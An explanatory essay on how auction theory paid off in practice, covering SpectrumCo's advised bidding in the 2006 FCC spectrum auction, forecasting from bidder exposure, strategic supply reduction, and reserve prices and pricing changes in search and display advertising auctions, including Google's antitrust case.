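In 2006 a group of American cable television companies, bidding together as SpectrumCo, bought mobile licences covering most of the United States for about a third less than established mobile operators paid for similar licences in the same auction. The Stanford economists Jeremy Bulow, Jonathan Levin and Paul Milgrom advised the group. Their 2009 paper, *Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions*, describes how it bid and puts the saving at more than $1.1 billion. The paper is unusually detailed evidence about a bidder's leverage. Anyone can check the bids, though the reasons behind them come from the advisers.

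### Who paid what

Auction 66 opened on 9 August 2006 with 168 bidders, in the simultaneous ascending format that the FCC had used since 1994. It ended on 18 September after 161 rounds, and 104 bidders won 1,087 of the 1,122 licences for nearly $13.9 billion (FCC, 2006).

The FCC had cut 90 MHz of similar spectrum into blocks and divided the country differently in each. To compare prices, economists divide a licence's price by its bandwidth in MHz and by the number of people it covers. A 20 MHz licence that covers 10 million people and sells for $90 million costs $0.45 per MHz per person.

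| Block | Bandwidth | Licences | Average price per MHz per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 MHz | 734 small areas | $0.417 |
| B | 20 MHz | 176 medium areas | $0.451 |
| C | 10 MHz | 176 medium areas | $0.548 |
| D, E and F | 10, 10 and 20 MHz | 12 large regions in each | $0.705 |

SpectrumCo bought almost entirely in the B block and paid $2.378 billion, or $0.45 per MHz per person. The other four of the five largest buyers paid $0.55 (Cingular), $0.63 (T-Mobile), $0.73 (Verizon) and $0.96 (MetroPCS), with an average of $0.68 across all their purchases combined. MetroPCS paid more partly because it bought in dense cities, where spectrum costs more.

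In the FCC's final results, SpectrumCo paid $468.2 million for 20 MHz in the New York area, and MetroPCS paid $363.9 million for 10 MHz covering the same 25.7 million people. SpectrumCo therefore paid 36 per cent less per MHz, so its discount did not come only from buying in cheaper places.

### When to quit

SpectrumCo had no mobile network and needed spectrum in every major city to compete with national operators, so it faced the exposure problem. Wireless DBS, a joint venture of the satellite television companies EchoStar and DirecTV, had the same problem and similar resources. Rough estimates before the auction suggested that at most one of them could succeed.

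Bulow and colleagues use an example with two licences, A and B, to show how an entrant should handle the problem. The pair is worth 10 to the entrant, and either licence alone is worth nothing. The entrant doesn't know how high its rivals will bid. The price of A is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10, and the price of B anything between 0 and 6. If the entrant buys both whatever they cost, it pays 5 + 3 = 8 on average, for an average profit of 2.

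The entrant can earn more by quitting when prices are high. Suppose B sells first. Once the entrant owns B, licence A adds 10 to the value of its holdings, so it will always go on to buy A, at an average price of 5. Owning B is therefore worth 10 − 5 = 5, and the entrant should stop bidding for B at 5. The price of B goes above 5 one time in six, and in those cases buying both licences would cost 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 on average, a loss of 0.5. Quitting avoids that loss, which raises the average profit by 0.5 ÷ 6 to 2.083.

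If A sells first, the same reasoning gives a limit of 7 and a profit of 2.45. Knowing A's price is more useful because it is the more uncertain of the two prices.

The entrant does best if both prices rise together and reach 6 for A and 2 for B at the same moment. If both rivals are still bidding then, it quits. A's rival is still bidding 4 times in 10 and B's rival 4 times in 6, so the entrant quits with probability 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.267. In those cases A would have cost 8 on average and B would have cost 4, for a loss of 2 on a pair worth 10. Avoiding that loss raises the average profit from 2 to 2 + 0.267 × 2 = 2.533.

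| How prices rise | When the entrant quits | Chance of quitting | Average loss avoided | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In any order | Never | 0 | None | 2 |
| B sells first | B passes 5 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 2.083 |
| Both at the same speed | Both reach about 3.7 | 0.243 | 1.7 | 2.41 |
| A sells first | A passes 7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.45 |
| A ahead of B | A at 6 and B at 2 | 0.267 | 2 | 2.533 |

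At prices of 6 for A and 2 for B, the entrant would just break even if either rival dropped out. If it won A at 6, it would expect to pay 4 for B. If it won B at 2, it would expect to pay 8 for A. Bulow and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Winning A at a price *p* brings the entrant *v* − *p* + *Q*, where *v* is what A is worth alone and *Q* is the average gain from then bidding for B, given how high B's price has already gone. The entrant should quit at the pair of prices where this sum is zero for both licences. In the example, the sum for A is 0 − 6 + (10 − 4) = 0.

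Most of the improvement over 2 comes from knowing when to quit. Steering A's price ahead of B's adds only about 0.12 to what the entrant would earn if both prices rose at the same speed. The calculation also assumes that the entrant knows the range of its rivals' values, which nobody outside those firms knew in 2006.

### Forecasting from budgets

An entrant that knew the final prices would have no exposure problem, since it could decide at once whether to stay in the auction. But forecasts made before spectrum auctions are poor. Analysts' revenue forecasts for Auction 66 ranged from $7 billion to $15 billion, and average prices in nine FCC auctions between 1996 and 2008 ranged from $0.18 to $4.37 per MHz per person.

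Bulow and colleagues found that bids in the early rounds give a much better forecast. They define a bidder's exposure in a round as the sum of its new bids and the high bids it still holds from earlier rounds, which is what it would have to pay if all of them won.

Suppose three firms have $5 billion each, and each wants as much spectrum as its money will buy. When the prices of all the licences add up to $10 billion, the firms are bidding for one and a half times the spectrum on sale, and their total exposure is $15 billion. As prices rise, each firm bids for less spectrum but still offers $5 billion. Bidding stops when the prices add up to $15 billion, a total anyone could have predicted much earlier by adding up the live bids.

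The forecast depends on firms having fixed budgets. If each firm instead bid for every licence priced below its value, total exposure could rise or fall as prices rose, depending on how sharply firms cut back. In one calculation by Bulow and colleagues, fixed-budget firms supply two-thirds of a $15 billion exposure, and final revenue is within 10 per cent of $15 billion under a wide range of assumptions about the other firms. With no fixed-budget firms, revenue under the same assumptions could be anywhere from about $12 billion to $24 billion.

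Large companies bid this way, instead of valuing each licence and bidding up to that value, partly because raising billions takes time, so bidding teams arrive with a sum that head office has already approved. Values are also extremely hard to estimate. Bulow and colleagues know of a successful bidder that valued a Chicago licence at $30 per person covered, plus or minus $60. A team that uncertain about absolute values can still judge which licences are good buys compared with others.

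They tested the idea on ten FCC auctions. In eight of them, total exposure reached 90 per cent of final revenue while revenue was still under half its final level. (They write nine, but their table shows two exceptions, at 52 and 82 per cent.) In Auction 66, exposure peaked at $14.2 billion in round 11, and the final total was $13.9 billion. From round 15 onwards, a bidder using current exposure to forecast final revenue would never have been off by more than 10 per cent, even though prices in round 15 were still 40 per cent below their final level.

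The match between $14.2 billion and $13.9 billion makes the theory look slightly more accurate than it was. The peak included about $2 billion from Wireless DBS, which soon left without buying anything. If every other bidder had already reached a fixed budget, revenue should have ended nearer $12 billion, so other firms evidently had more to spend than they had shown. In smaller auctions, exposure sometimes peaked well above final revenue because bidders who wanted only a few particular licences dropped out when they lost them.

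### Round 9 and the switch

Early bidding in Auction 66 concentrated on the large regional licences, which looked like the easiest way to assemble a national network. Six of them together covered the mainland. The FCC had set nearly the same starting price per MHz per person everywhere, and almost everyone bid the minimum increment, so prices rose as fast in the Mississippi Valley as in the Northeast, even though the final prices were sure to differ. If this had continued, bidding would have closed first in the cheap interior regions, and SpectrumCo could have owned the middle of the country before learning what New York and Los Angeles would cost. Worse, it and Wireless DBS might each have won part of the interior, leaving at least one of them with a network it couldn't complete.

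On the first Monday morning of the auction, in round 9, SpectrumCo doubled the prices of all the Northeast and West licences in one step, from about $0.20 to $0.40 per MHz per person. Its team called this the "shake-out tactic". SpectrumCo thought these jump bids were unlikely to win, but it wanted the uncertain prices to rise before the others, as A's price does in the example, so that it would find out sooner whether to quit.

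The jump also left Wireless DBS two hours, the time between rounds, to decide whether to commit hundreds of millions of dollars more and to get approval from the management of two companies. It first used a waiver, which let it sit out a round without losing its right to bid. Its exposure then fell from $2.025 billion in round 12 to $196 million in round 13, and soon to nothing. It later complained to the FCC that the rules put new entrants at a disadvantage.

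Other firms topped SpectrumCo's jump bids, and the regional prices kept climbing. By Monday evening the high bids totalled just over $5 billion on the 40 MHz of regional licences, but only $737 million on the smaller licences covering the other 50 MHz. If total spending was going to be about $14 billion, firms were using up their budgets on the regional licences and would have little left for the smaller ones. SpectrumCo moved to the smaller licences on Tuesday morning, alone among the major bidders. At midday on Wednesday its advisers forecast that these would sell for at most $6.7 billion, and they eventually sold for $6.2 billion.

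SpectrumCo still had to assemble a national network from the 176 areas in each block. It first bid for 30 MHz in the major cities, then gradually gave up the C block there to rivals and used the freed bidding rights to bid for the B block in smaller places. Whenever a rival outbid it for a B licence, it almost always bid again.

Continuing to bid was expensive in places like Lexington, Kentucky. If every firm spends a fixed budget, total prices fall by a dollar for every dollar a firm stops bidding. SpectrumCo was buying about 40 per cent of the smaller licences, so giving up Lexington would have saved it about 40 cents on its other licences for each dollar of the Lexington bid. But giving up might have looked weak and encouraged another bidder to try for New York, where one more round could cost $50 million. SpectrumCo kept bidding, and ended with licences covering 91.2 per cent of the population.

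### How much the advice earned

The $1.1 billion figure compares SpectrumCo with the four other largest buyers, and other comparisons give less. Against the average price in the whole auction, $0.54, the saving is a little under half a billion dollars. Against the A block there is no saving overall, because those licences were cheaper than SpectrumCo's. (In the five largest markets the B licences were 21 per cent cheaper than the A licences. Elsewhere A was about 15 per cent cheaper.)

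SpectrumCo also would not have paid the incumbents' prices if it had bid badly. Its licences would have cost more than $3.5 billion at those prices, and its exposure never went much above $2.5 billion. Without the forecast, it would more likely have quit or bought an incomplete network. The value of the advice therefore depends on what the whole set of licences was worth to the cable companies, which nobody could observe in 2006.

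A later sale gives a rough estimate of the licences' value. In December 2011 SpectrumCo agreed to sell 122 of its licences, covering 259 million people, to Verizon Wireless for $3.6 billion, according to the companies' announcement in Light Reading's *MSOs Sell Spectrum to Verizon* (2011). That is about $0.70 per MHz per person, close to what the incumbents had paid in 2006. Next TV's *Comcast, TWC And BHN Sell Spectrum To Verizon Wireless For $3.6 Billion* gives the original purchase as 137 licences for $2.37 billion. The group made about $1.2 billion in five years, or roughly 8 per cent a year before costs, and still had the proceeds or use of the other 15 licences. The price may also reflect marketing agreements the companies signed at the same time.

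The cable companies never used the spectrum to compete with Verizon. The Los Angeles Times' *Verizon Wireless in $3.6-billion spectrum deal with cable giants* (2011) described the sale as a sign that the companies were not eager to spend billions on their own wireless business. In Converge Digest's *The FCC approved the Verizon Wireless-SpectrumCo deal, subject to the following conditions*, Verizon Wireless's chief executive called the spectrum "previously unused". The advice made money for the companies, but mobile customers did not get a new national operator.

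If firms were spending fixed budgets, the discount probably cost the government little. SpectrumCo spent close to its limit, so it would not have paid much more with a worse strategy. The incumbents bore most of the cost, because their money bought less spectrum than it could have.

It is harder to say how much of this was skill. Bulow and colleagues, who advised SpectrumCo, acknowledge that "luck surely contributed". Other large bidders could have moved into the B block and raised SpectrumCo's costs, but didn't. The jump bid may also have mattered less than it seems. At the final regional prices, a network like SpectrumCo's would have cost about $3.7 billion, so Wireless DBS, which was offering around $2 billion, would have had to leave the regional licences anyway. The jump bid's more important effect may have been to make Wireless DBS leave before it thought of switching to the B block.

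This is also only one case, and advisers choose which cases to publish. Auctionomics, Milgrom's consulting company, advertises the 2006 result and a Canadian sale in which its client paid about half as much as one competitor and a fifth as much as another. Other companies in these auctions hire experts too, and consultants have little reason to write papers about clients who overpaid or won nothing. An estimate of what advice earns on average would have to include those failures.

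The forecast was more a discovery about data than a piece of theory. Anyone could have added up the FCC's published bids, but Bulow and colleagues had the idea that the total would predict the final price. They got it by departing from traditional auction theory, which starts from what bidders think the goods are worth. The quitting rule in the two-licence example is ordinary game theory, and it shows why such a forecast is useful to a bidder.

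### Google in 2008

The forecast failed in the FCC's next large sale, the 2008 auction of 700 MHz frequencies. Exposure peaked at $25.6 billion in round 27, but the auction raised $19.6 billion. An entrant that relied on exposure would have expected prices about 30 per cent too high, and might have quit even though it could afford the final prices.

Google caused much of the error. It had lobbied the FCC to make the winner of the C block open its network to any device and any application. The FCC attached this condition, but would offer the spectrum again without it if bids on the block fell short of a reserve of about $4.6 billion. Google bid $4.7 billion for a national package of C licences and stopped bidding when Verizon topped that. Brusco, Lopomo and Marx (2008), in *The "Google Effect" in the FCC's 700 MHz Auction*, point out that Google secured the open-network rule without buying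 any licences.

Total exposure had included Google's $4.7 billion as though Google would spend it somewhere. Google had offered the money only to meet the reserve, so it no longer counted as demand once the reserve had been met. Bulow and colleagues say this possibility was widely discussed before the auction, so a bidder who followed the industry news could have corrected the forecast. They give it as a reason not to bid mechanically.

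Google risked having to buy a $4.7 billion national licence if Verizon stayed out. It had to raise its own bid in ten rounds to reach the reserve, according to Engadget's *Google elaborates on the C Block auction, still happy with the results* (2008), and it said afterwards that it would have taken the licences at a price somewhat above the reserve. Still, its gain came mainly from getting the rule written before the auction, which owed more to lobbying than to bidding.

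### How the FCC responded

After the 2006 auction, the FCC restricted jump bids. Its *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008* (2007) announced that the auction would open with only one permitted bid amount on each licence outside the C block. Earlier auctions had allowed up to nine. The FCC reasoned that bidders rarely used the higher amounts to show what a licence was worth to them and more often used them to signal to rivals. It also let each bidder withdraw high bids in only one round, because it suspected that some had used withdrawals anti-competitively.

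Bulow and colleagues argue that limiting jump bids can do harm. In their model, rivals bid up to their true values, so the entrant pays what each licence was worth to the firm that lost it. The entrant's profit therefore equals the net gain from moving the licences, and a rule that lowers that profit also lowers the total gain.

The argument has weaknesses, some of which they raise themselves. The model has one entrant, but Auction 66 had two, and SpectrumCo had no reason to care what its jump bid cost the other. Rivals can also influence which prices rise first. Suppose an entrant values a pair of licences at 2 and either alone at nothing. One rival will pay up to 1 for the first licence, and another values the second at somewhere between 0 and 3. If the second licence's price rises first, the entrant knows that the first will cost it 1, and it wins the pair whenever that is efficient. But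 the second rival can push up the price of the first licence instead. The entrant then has to decide whether to buy that licence without knowing what the second will cost, and it drops out before the price reaches 1. The second rival gets its licence for almost nothing, even if it would have been efficient for the entrant to win the pair.

In 2008 the FCC allowed package bids on the C block, which addressed the exposure problem directly. These bids protect an entrant even if it has hired no one who knows how to time a jump bid, so they reduced the advantage of being well advised.

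Sometimes the regulator takes a gain back years later. In 2015 the satellite company Dish won licences through two affiliates that had claimed discounts meant for small businesses. The FCC eventually ruled the affiliates ineligible and recovered the licences. It resold most of them in June 2026, according to Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B*.

### Station owners who held back supply

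Bidders can also gain when an auction's design relies on a false assumption about them. The incentive auction of 2016–17 was strategy-proof only for owners of a single television station. Owners of several stations withheld some of them, and Weyl and Milgrom disagreed about how much this had cost.

Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, have since estimated how much withholding stations could raise payments. They used cash-flow data to estimate each station's value as a business, then simulated the auction twice. In the first simulation, every station bid its true value. In the second, firms with several stations chose which to withhold, given what the other owners were doing. Withholding raised total payments to stations by 13.5 per cent at the 84 MHz that the real auction cleared, and by 42.4 per cent at the FCC's original target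 of 126 MHz. Withholding a few stations could raise payments substantially, so owners would not have needed to coordinate widely.

If the 13.5 per cent applied to the $10.1 billion that the FCC paid, the extra cost would be about $1.2 billion. Milgrom had cited an estimate of about $100 million, but that counted only what private equity investors, who held a small fraction of the jointly owned stations, made by withholding. In the simulation, owners of a single station gained almost as much in percentage terms as owners of several, because they received the higher prices too.

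The simulations assume that strategic bidding is limited to regions and that every eligible station took part, and they produce much lower payments than the real auction did. Doraszelski and colleagues relaxed both assumptions as far as they could and concluded that their main results probably understate the effect.

Three private equity firms bought 48 stations between 2011 and 2015 for at least $380 million, according to *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of the same research. They gave up 19 in the auction, mostly at substantial profits, and sold another 26 soon afterwards at a loss. The researchers estimate that one firm earned a 509 per cent return, which they think would have been impossible without strategic bidding. These results are consistent with withholding, although a speculator who bid honestly would also have been left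 with some stations that the FCC did not need.

Withholding takes much less theory than SpectrumCo's campaign did. Any monopolist knows that selling less can raise the price. The investors needed to know which stations would be hard to fit into the remaining channels and that the rules treated commonly owned stations separately.

Doraszelski and colleagues propose a rule that would stop an owner from withholding a station while offering one with a higher broadcast volume, the FCC's measure of a station's audience and of how many other stations it interferes with. In their simulations, the rule removes 71 to 89 per cent of the increase in payments. They don't know whether it would survive a legal challenge.

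## What theory was worth to a seller: advertising auctions

The evidence for what SpectrumCo's advisers achieved comes from one auction. A search engine holds an auction whenever somebody types a query that advertisers want to appear beside, so it can change a rule for some queries and compare the revenue with that from the rest. Advertising auctions therefore give the most direct measurements of how much a designer's choices affect revenue. But advertisers on the largest search engine had few alternatives, so not everything it earned from its auction rules is evidence for the theory.

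### How a search engine sells positions

A search for running shoes may bring up several advertisements above the ordinary results. Higher positions attract more clicks, and advertisers bid an amount per click. In the late 1990s the company that became Overture, which Yahoo later bought, charged each advertiser its own bid. Advertisers kept lowering their bids to just above the next one down, then outbidding each other again, so prices rose and fell in cycles. In 2002 Google began charging each advertiser the next bid below its own. Economists later named this rule the generalized second-price auction.

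Honest bidding is not always the best strategy in the generalized second-price auction, even though the format resembles Vickrey's. Suppose two positions draw 100 and 60 clicks a day, and a click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $6 to B and $3 to C. If all three bid their values, A takes the top position, pays $6 a click for 100 clicks and makes $400 a day. If A bids $5 instead, it drops to the lower position, pays $3 a click for 60 clicks and makes $420 a day.

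Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which the FCC declined to use for packages of licences, each winner pays the value that its presence takes away from the other bidders, and bidding honestly is the best strategy. Without A, B would get 100 clicks worth $600 and C would get 60 clicks worth $180, a total of $780. With A in the auction, B gets 60 clicks worth $360 and C gets none. A therefore pays 780 − 360 = $420, or $4.20 a click. B displaces only C, so it pays the $180 that C loses, or $3 a click. The search engine collects $600.

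The generalized second-price auction can also produce this result. If B bids $4.20 instead of $6, A pays $4.20 a click for the top position, B pays $3 for the lower one, and no advertiser can gain by changing its bid. At $4.20 a click, B would be equally happy in either position, since it would gain (6 − 4.20) × 100 = $180 from the top one and (6 − 3) × 60 = $180 from the lower one. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz showed in 2007 that advertisers would arrive at these payments if prices rose gradually and each advertiser dropped out once it no longer preferred to move up.

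In another equilibrium, B bids $5 and the search engine collects $680. In yet another, B bids $4.20, C bids $1, and the search engine collects $480. So the theory narrows down what advertisers will pay under Google's rule but does not determine the exact amount.

A search engine that already uses the generalized second-price rule also has a reason to keep it. If it switched to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule and B kept bidding $4.20 out of habit, A's payment would fall from $420 to $348 until B learned to bid $6. As with the doctors' match, theorists explained the generalized second-price rule after it was already in use and earning money.

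### Deriving the best reserve price

Theory was more useful for setting the reserve price. Suppose a seller has an item that is worth nothing to them and one possible buyer, whose value for it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The buyer accepts a price *r* with probability 1 − *r*, so the seller earns *r*(1 − *r*) on average, which is largest at *r* = 1/2.

The same trade-off determines the reserve in a second-price auction with *N* bidders and any distribution of values. Let *F*(*r*) be the chance that a bidder's value is below *r*, and *f*(*r*) the density at *r*, or how likely a value is to fall close to *r*. Suppose the seller raises the reserve by a tiny amount *d*.

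- The seller gains *d* when exactly one bidder is above the reserve, because that bidder pays the reserve. The probability of this is *N* × (1 − *F*(*r*)) × *F*(*r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>.
- The seller loses a sale at price *r* when the only bidder above the old reserve falls short of the new one. The probability of this is about *N* × *f*(*r*) × *d* × *F*(*r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>.

The gain and the loss balance when 1 − *F*(*r*) = *r* × *f*(*r*). The number of bidders cancels out, so the best reserve is the same for two bidders as for twenty. Rearranged, the condition is

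*r* − (1 − *F*(*r*)) / *f*(*r*) = 0.

Myerson called the expression on the left the virtual value of a bidder whose value is *r*. It adjusts *r* downward because bidders know their own values and the seller does not. If the seller lets a bidder with a low value win more often, bidders with higher values can copy its bids, so the seller has to leave them more profit. The adjustment is large when many bidders have values above *r* and few have values near it. For values uniform between 0 and 1, *F*(*v*) = *v* and *f*(*v*) = 1, so the virtual value is 2*v* − 1, which is zero at 1/2. A bidder with a value of 0.4 has a virtual value of −0.2, so the seller does better on average by keeping the item than by selling it to that bidder.

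With two such bidders and no reserve, the seller earns 1/3 on average. With a reserve of 1/2, both bidders' values are above the reserve a quarter of the time, and the winner then pays the lower value, which averages 2/3. Half the time only one bidder's value is above the reserve, and that bidder pays 1/2. Otherwise nobody buys. Average revenue is 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12, 25 per cent more than without a reserve.

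The bidders' combined profit falls from 1/3 to 1/6, while the seller gains only 1/12. The other 1/12 is lost because the item sometimes goes unsold even though a bidder values it.

### More bidders, more positions

With six bidders, revenue without a reserve is already 5/7, or 0.714. A reserve of 1/2 raises it only to 0.717, a gain of about 0.3 per cent, because competition usually pushes the price above 1/2 anyway. The reserve affects the result only if at most one of the six values is above 1/2, which has a probability of 7/64.

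A search engine with plenty of advertisers may still need a reserve, because it sells several positions at once and the advertisers competing for the lowest one are not the strongest. In a sample of six values the fourth-highest averages 3/7, which has a virtual value of −1/7. Myerson showed that the seller's average revenue equals the average virtual value of whoever wins, and the result extends to several positions if each is weighted by its clicks. So filling a fourth position costs the seller money on average, because it gives the advertisers above a cheaper alternative and lowers what they will pay for a better place.

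| Sale, with values uniform from 0 to 1 | No reserve | Reserve of 1/2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, two bidders | 0.333 | 0.417 | 25% |
| One item, six bidders | 0.714 | 0.717 | 0.3% |
| Four positions with relative clicks of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, six bidders | 1.086 | 1.246 | 15% |

(The last row assumes Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which the generalized second-price auction can also produce.)

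The example with A, B and C shows how a reserve price also raises the price of the top position. Suppose the search engine sets a reserve of $4. C drops out, but it would not have won a position anyway. B now pays $4 instead of $3 for the lower position and makes (6 − 4) × 60 = $120. It would therefore bid up to $4.80 for the top position, since (6 − 4.80) × 100 is also $120. A pays $4.80 a click instead of $4.20, although its own value is far above the reserve. Total revenue rises from $600 to $720.

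### The Yahoo experiment

Yahoo tested these ideas on its own search advertising. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023), in *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions*, describe an experiment on 461,648 keywords, the search terms on which advertisers bid. Schwarz worked at Yahoo's research laboratory when they ran it. They randomly assigned the keywords to a treatment group with new reserve prices or a control group that kept the old reserve price of 10 cents a click.

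To calculate a reserve, Ostrovsky and Schwarz needed the distribution of advertisers' values, but Yahoo could see only bids. Advertisers in a generalized second-price auction usually bid less than their value, as B does by bidding $4.20 when its value is $6. Ostrovsky and Schwarz therefore assumed that the advertisers were in equilibrium and that their values followed a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very high. For each keyword, they looked for the distribution that would have produced bids like the real ones, then solved for the reserve at which the virtual value is zero.

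The median estimated optimal reserve was 20 cents, twice the reserve in use. Yahoo set the new reserves between the old and calculated levels. This was a sensible hedge, because the calculation depended on an assumed distribution and a reserve that is too high can leave a page with no advertisements.

Revenue rose substantially after the change, as the theory predicted. Because Yahoo assigned the keywords at random, this is much better evidence than anybody has for the spectrum auctions. Growth in search traffic, for example, would have raised revenue in both groups of keywords.

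It is less certain what part of the theory deserves the credit. The control group stayed at 10 cents, so it doesn't show what a manager would have earned by raising every reserve to 15. According to an early draft, *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (2009), Yahoo had already raised its reserves from 1 cent to 10 without guidance from theory, so somebody there had rightly sensed that reserves should go up. Theory added a number for each keyword and a reason to expect that 10 cents was still too low for most of them.

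The comparison could also overstate the gain. An advertiser with a fixed monthly budget that pays more for the treated keywords has less left for the others. This would make the control group look worse than it would have without the experiment. Advertisers can also take months to move their spending elsewhere.

The draft's acknowledgments include Yahoo's engineers, "without whom this project could never have been implemented", and Preston McAfee, who had helped design the FCC's spectrum auctions. Myerson published the formula in 1981. To make money from it, Yahoo needed bidding records, a way to infer bidders' values from them, software that could run hundreds of thousands of different reserve prices, and a willingness to try.

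### Display advertising

Publishers sell many display advertisements, the banners and pictures on web pages, through exchanges that auction each impression (one showing of an advertisement to one person). In a field experiment at a large publisher, *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* found that setting reserve prices raised revenue by 35 per cent compared with a reserve of zero.

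In *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*, an earlier version of the research, Choi and Mela (2018) found that advertisers raised their bids when the reserve went up. Textbook theory predicts that a reserve should not make anyone in a second-price auction bid more. They attribute the increase to advertisers needing a minimum number of impressions for a campaign to be worth running. Suppose an advertiser bids $2 for a thousand impressions and the reserve rises to $2.50. If it has no minimum, it leaves. If it needs 100,000 impressions that month to reach enough people, it may pay more than $2.50 to get them.

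Choi and Mela built this constraint into their model of bidding, and in the published paper they estimate that the resulting reserves raise revenue by nine percentage points more than reserves that ignore it. The gain came from learning a fact about advertisers that the standard model leaves out, but they still used standard theory to turn that fact into a price.

The 35 per cent is measured against having no reserve at all, and few large publishers lack one. When Yahoo replaced its manually chosen floors with an algorithm on its own display pages, starting in June 2021, it estimated the gain at 1.3 per cent of annual revenue, and at 2.5 per cent on video advertisements. The two results are not strictly comparable, because exchanges had largely moved to first-price auctions by then, but the difference in baselines probably explains much of the gap. A seller whose staff already set rough floors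 has less to gain from the theory than a seller with no reserve, though 1.3 per cent is still a large sum in a large business.

### Google's pricing changes

Google changed the pricing rules themselves, and a court case made some of the details public. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. He described three changes through which Google raised text-ad prices, by between 5 and 15 per cent at a time. Three successive rises of 10 per cent would increase prices by 33 per cent in total.

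All three build on the way Google ranks advertisements. Google multiplies a bid by the predicted click rate, along with other measures of quality, because it earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 and Google expects 10 per cent of viewers to click, for a score of 0.20. The runner-up bids $3 with an expected click rate of 4 per cent, for a score of 0.12. The winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score, which is 0.12 ÷ 0.10 = $1.20.

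**Squashing** narrows the gap between predicted click rates. If Google treats the runner-up's rate as 4.4 per cent instead of 4, the runner-up's score rises to 0.132 and the winner pays $1.32, or 10 per cent more, even though the bids and the order on the page are the same.

**Format pricing** is the pricing of advertisements with extras such as additional links, which take up more room and attract more clicks. Google raised what advertisers paid for these larger formats.

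The randomized auction sometimes swaps two advertisements whose scores are close. The advertiser in front can avoid losing its place by bidding far enough ahead, and the one behind can bid more to get within range of a swap. An advertiser's price depends on the bid below its own, so raising its own bid does not directly raise its price. But when everyone bids more, the bids that set prices rise too.

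Squashing has a basis in auction theory. Suppose bidders' values are uniformly distributed, between 0 and 2 for a strong bidder and between 0 and 1 for a weak one. The strong bidder's virtual value is 2*v* − 2 and the weak bidder's is 2*v* − 1. If the strong bidder's value is 1.4 and the weak bidder's is 0.95, their virtual values are 0.8 and 0.9, so a seller maximizing revenue should sell to the weak bidder. The strong bidder therefore has to bid more than it would need to beat its rival in an ordinary auction. Squashing handicaps the stronger advertisement in a similar way.

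### Theory, market power and private data

Optimal reserves are a form of monopoly pricing. A monopolist weighing a higher margin against lost customers sets its price by the same condition, 1 − *F*(*r*) = *r* × *f*(*r*). Using this condition to set a reserve assumes that a bidder who leaves gets nothing elsewhere. In the two-bidder example, the reserve cuts each bidder's average profit from 1/6 to 1/12. If another seller offered the same item without a reserve, bidders would have reason to go there, and the first seller would have to lower its reserve or lose them.

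Google handled nearly 90 per cent of general searches in the United States, so an advertiser who objected to a 10 per cent price increase could not move most of its spending to another search engine without losing most of its audience. A seller can use squashing and randomization to raise prices, but they don't stop customers from leaving. Google's position did that, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced this position to exclusive contracts that made Google the default search engine on phones and browsers. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that those contracts were the violation, while the price increases were evidence that Google had monopoly power. PPC Land's *google emphasizes ai competition after court rejects chrome breakup demands* describes a systematic scheme of price manipulation, which goes further than the judgment against Google.

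Google disputes the finding. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) quotes its appeal brief, which says Google "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" through innovation and investment. If so, some of the price increases may have reflected better advertisements. Outsiders would find this hard to test, because the price per click does not show how much a click is now worth.

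Google's data were also private. It could see every bid, predict every click rate, and test a change on a small share of traffic to measure how advertisers responded before adopting it. An advertiser saw its own bills and could not easily tell a rule change from an ordinary shift in rivals' bids. A seller needs surprisingly few past bids to set a usable reserve price, but a competitor that knew the same theory and had none of Google's traffic could not have tuned squashing to produce a 10 per cent increase.

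Nobody has divided Google's gain into these three parts, and the published evidence is not enough to do so. Yahoo's experiment shows that a search engine much weaker than Google could earn more by using the theory, so market power was not the only source of gains. Yahoo's advertisers could also switch to Google. Yahoo's result is therefore the better guide to what theory can do for an ordinary seller, while Google's indicates what it can do for a seller that has captive customers and can run experiments on live traffic.

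### The disclosure remedy

In September 2025 the court ordered Google, among other remedies, to publicly disclose material changes to its text-ad auctions. The court refused to make Google give advertisers more detailed data on individual queries or restore an option to bid only on an exact search phrase, because the plaintiffs had not shown that either step would promote competition.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (5 December 2025) requires Google to report changes in its text-ad auction periodically to the plaintiffs and to a Technical Committee, a panel of experts that oversees compliance. For each change, Google must either point to its public disclosure or explain why none is necessary, and the plaintiffs can challenge a disclosure they find inadequate. The plaintiffs are to propose which kinds of change Google must report and how often. Public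 disclosures may not reveal trade secrets. Experiments are exempt, but Google must disclose any change that results from one.

Disclosure reduces Google's advantage in information but not its market power. An advertiser who learns that Google has begun swapping close competitors can decide whether the top position is still worth defending, or can ask whoever runs its bidding software to check. But it cannot move its spending to another search engine of the same size. Google can also still learn from experiments that advertisers don't know about.

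The judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states gave notice of their own appeal the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). They had wanted stronger measures, including the sale of Google's Chrome browser. In May the judge refused to suspend parts of the judgment during the appeal but left Google free to ask again. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the harm from the data-sharing provisions was still too remote to assess.

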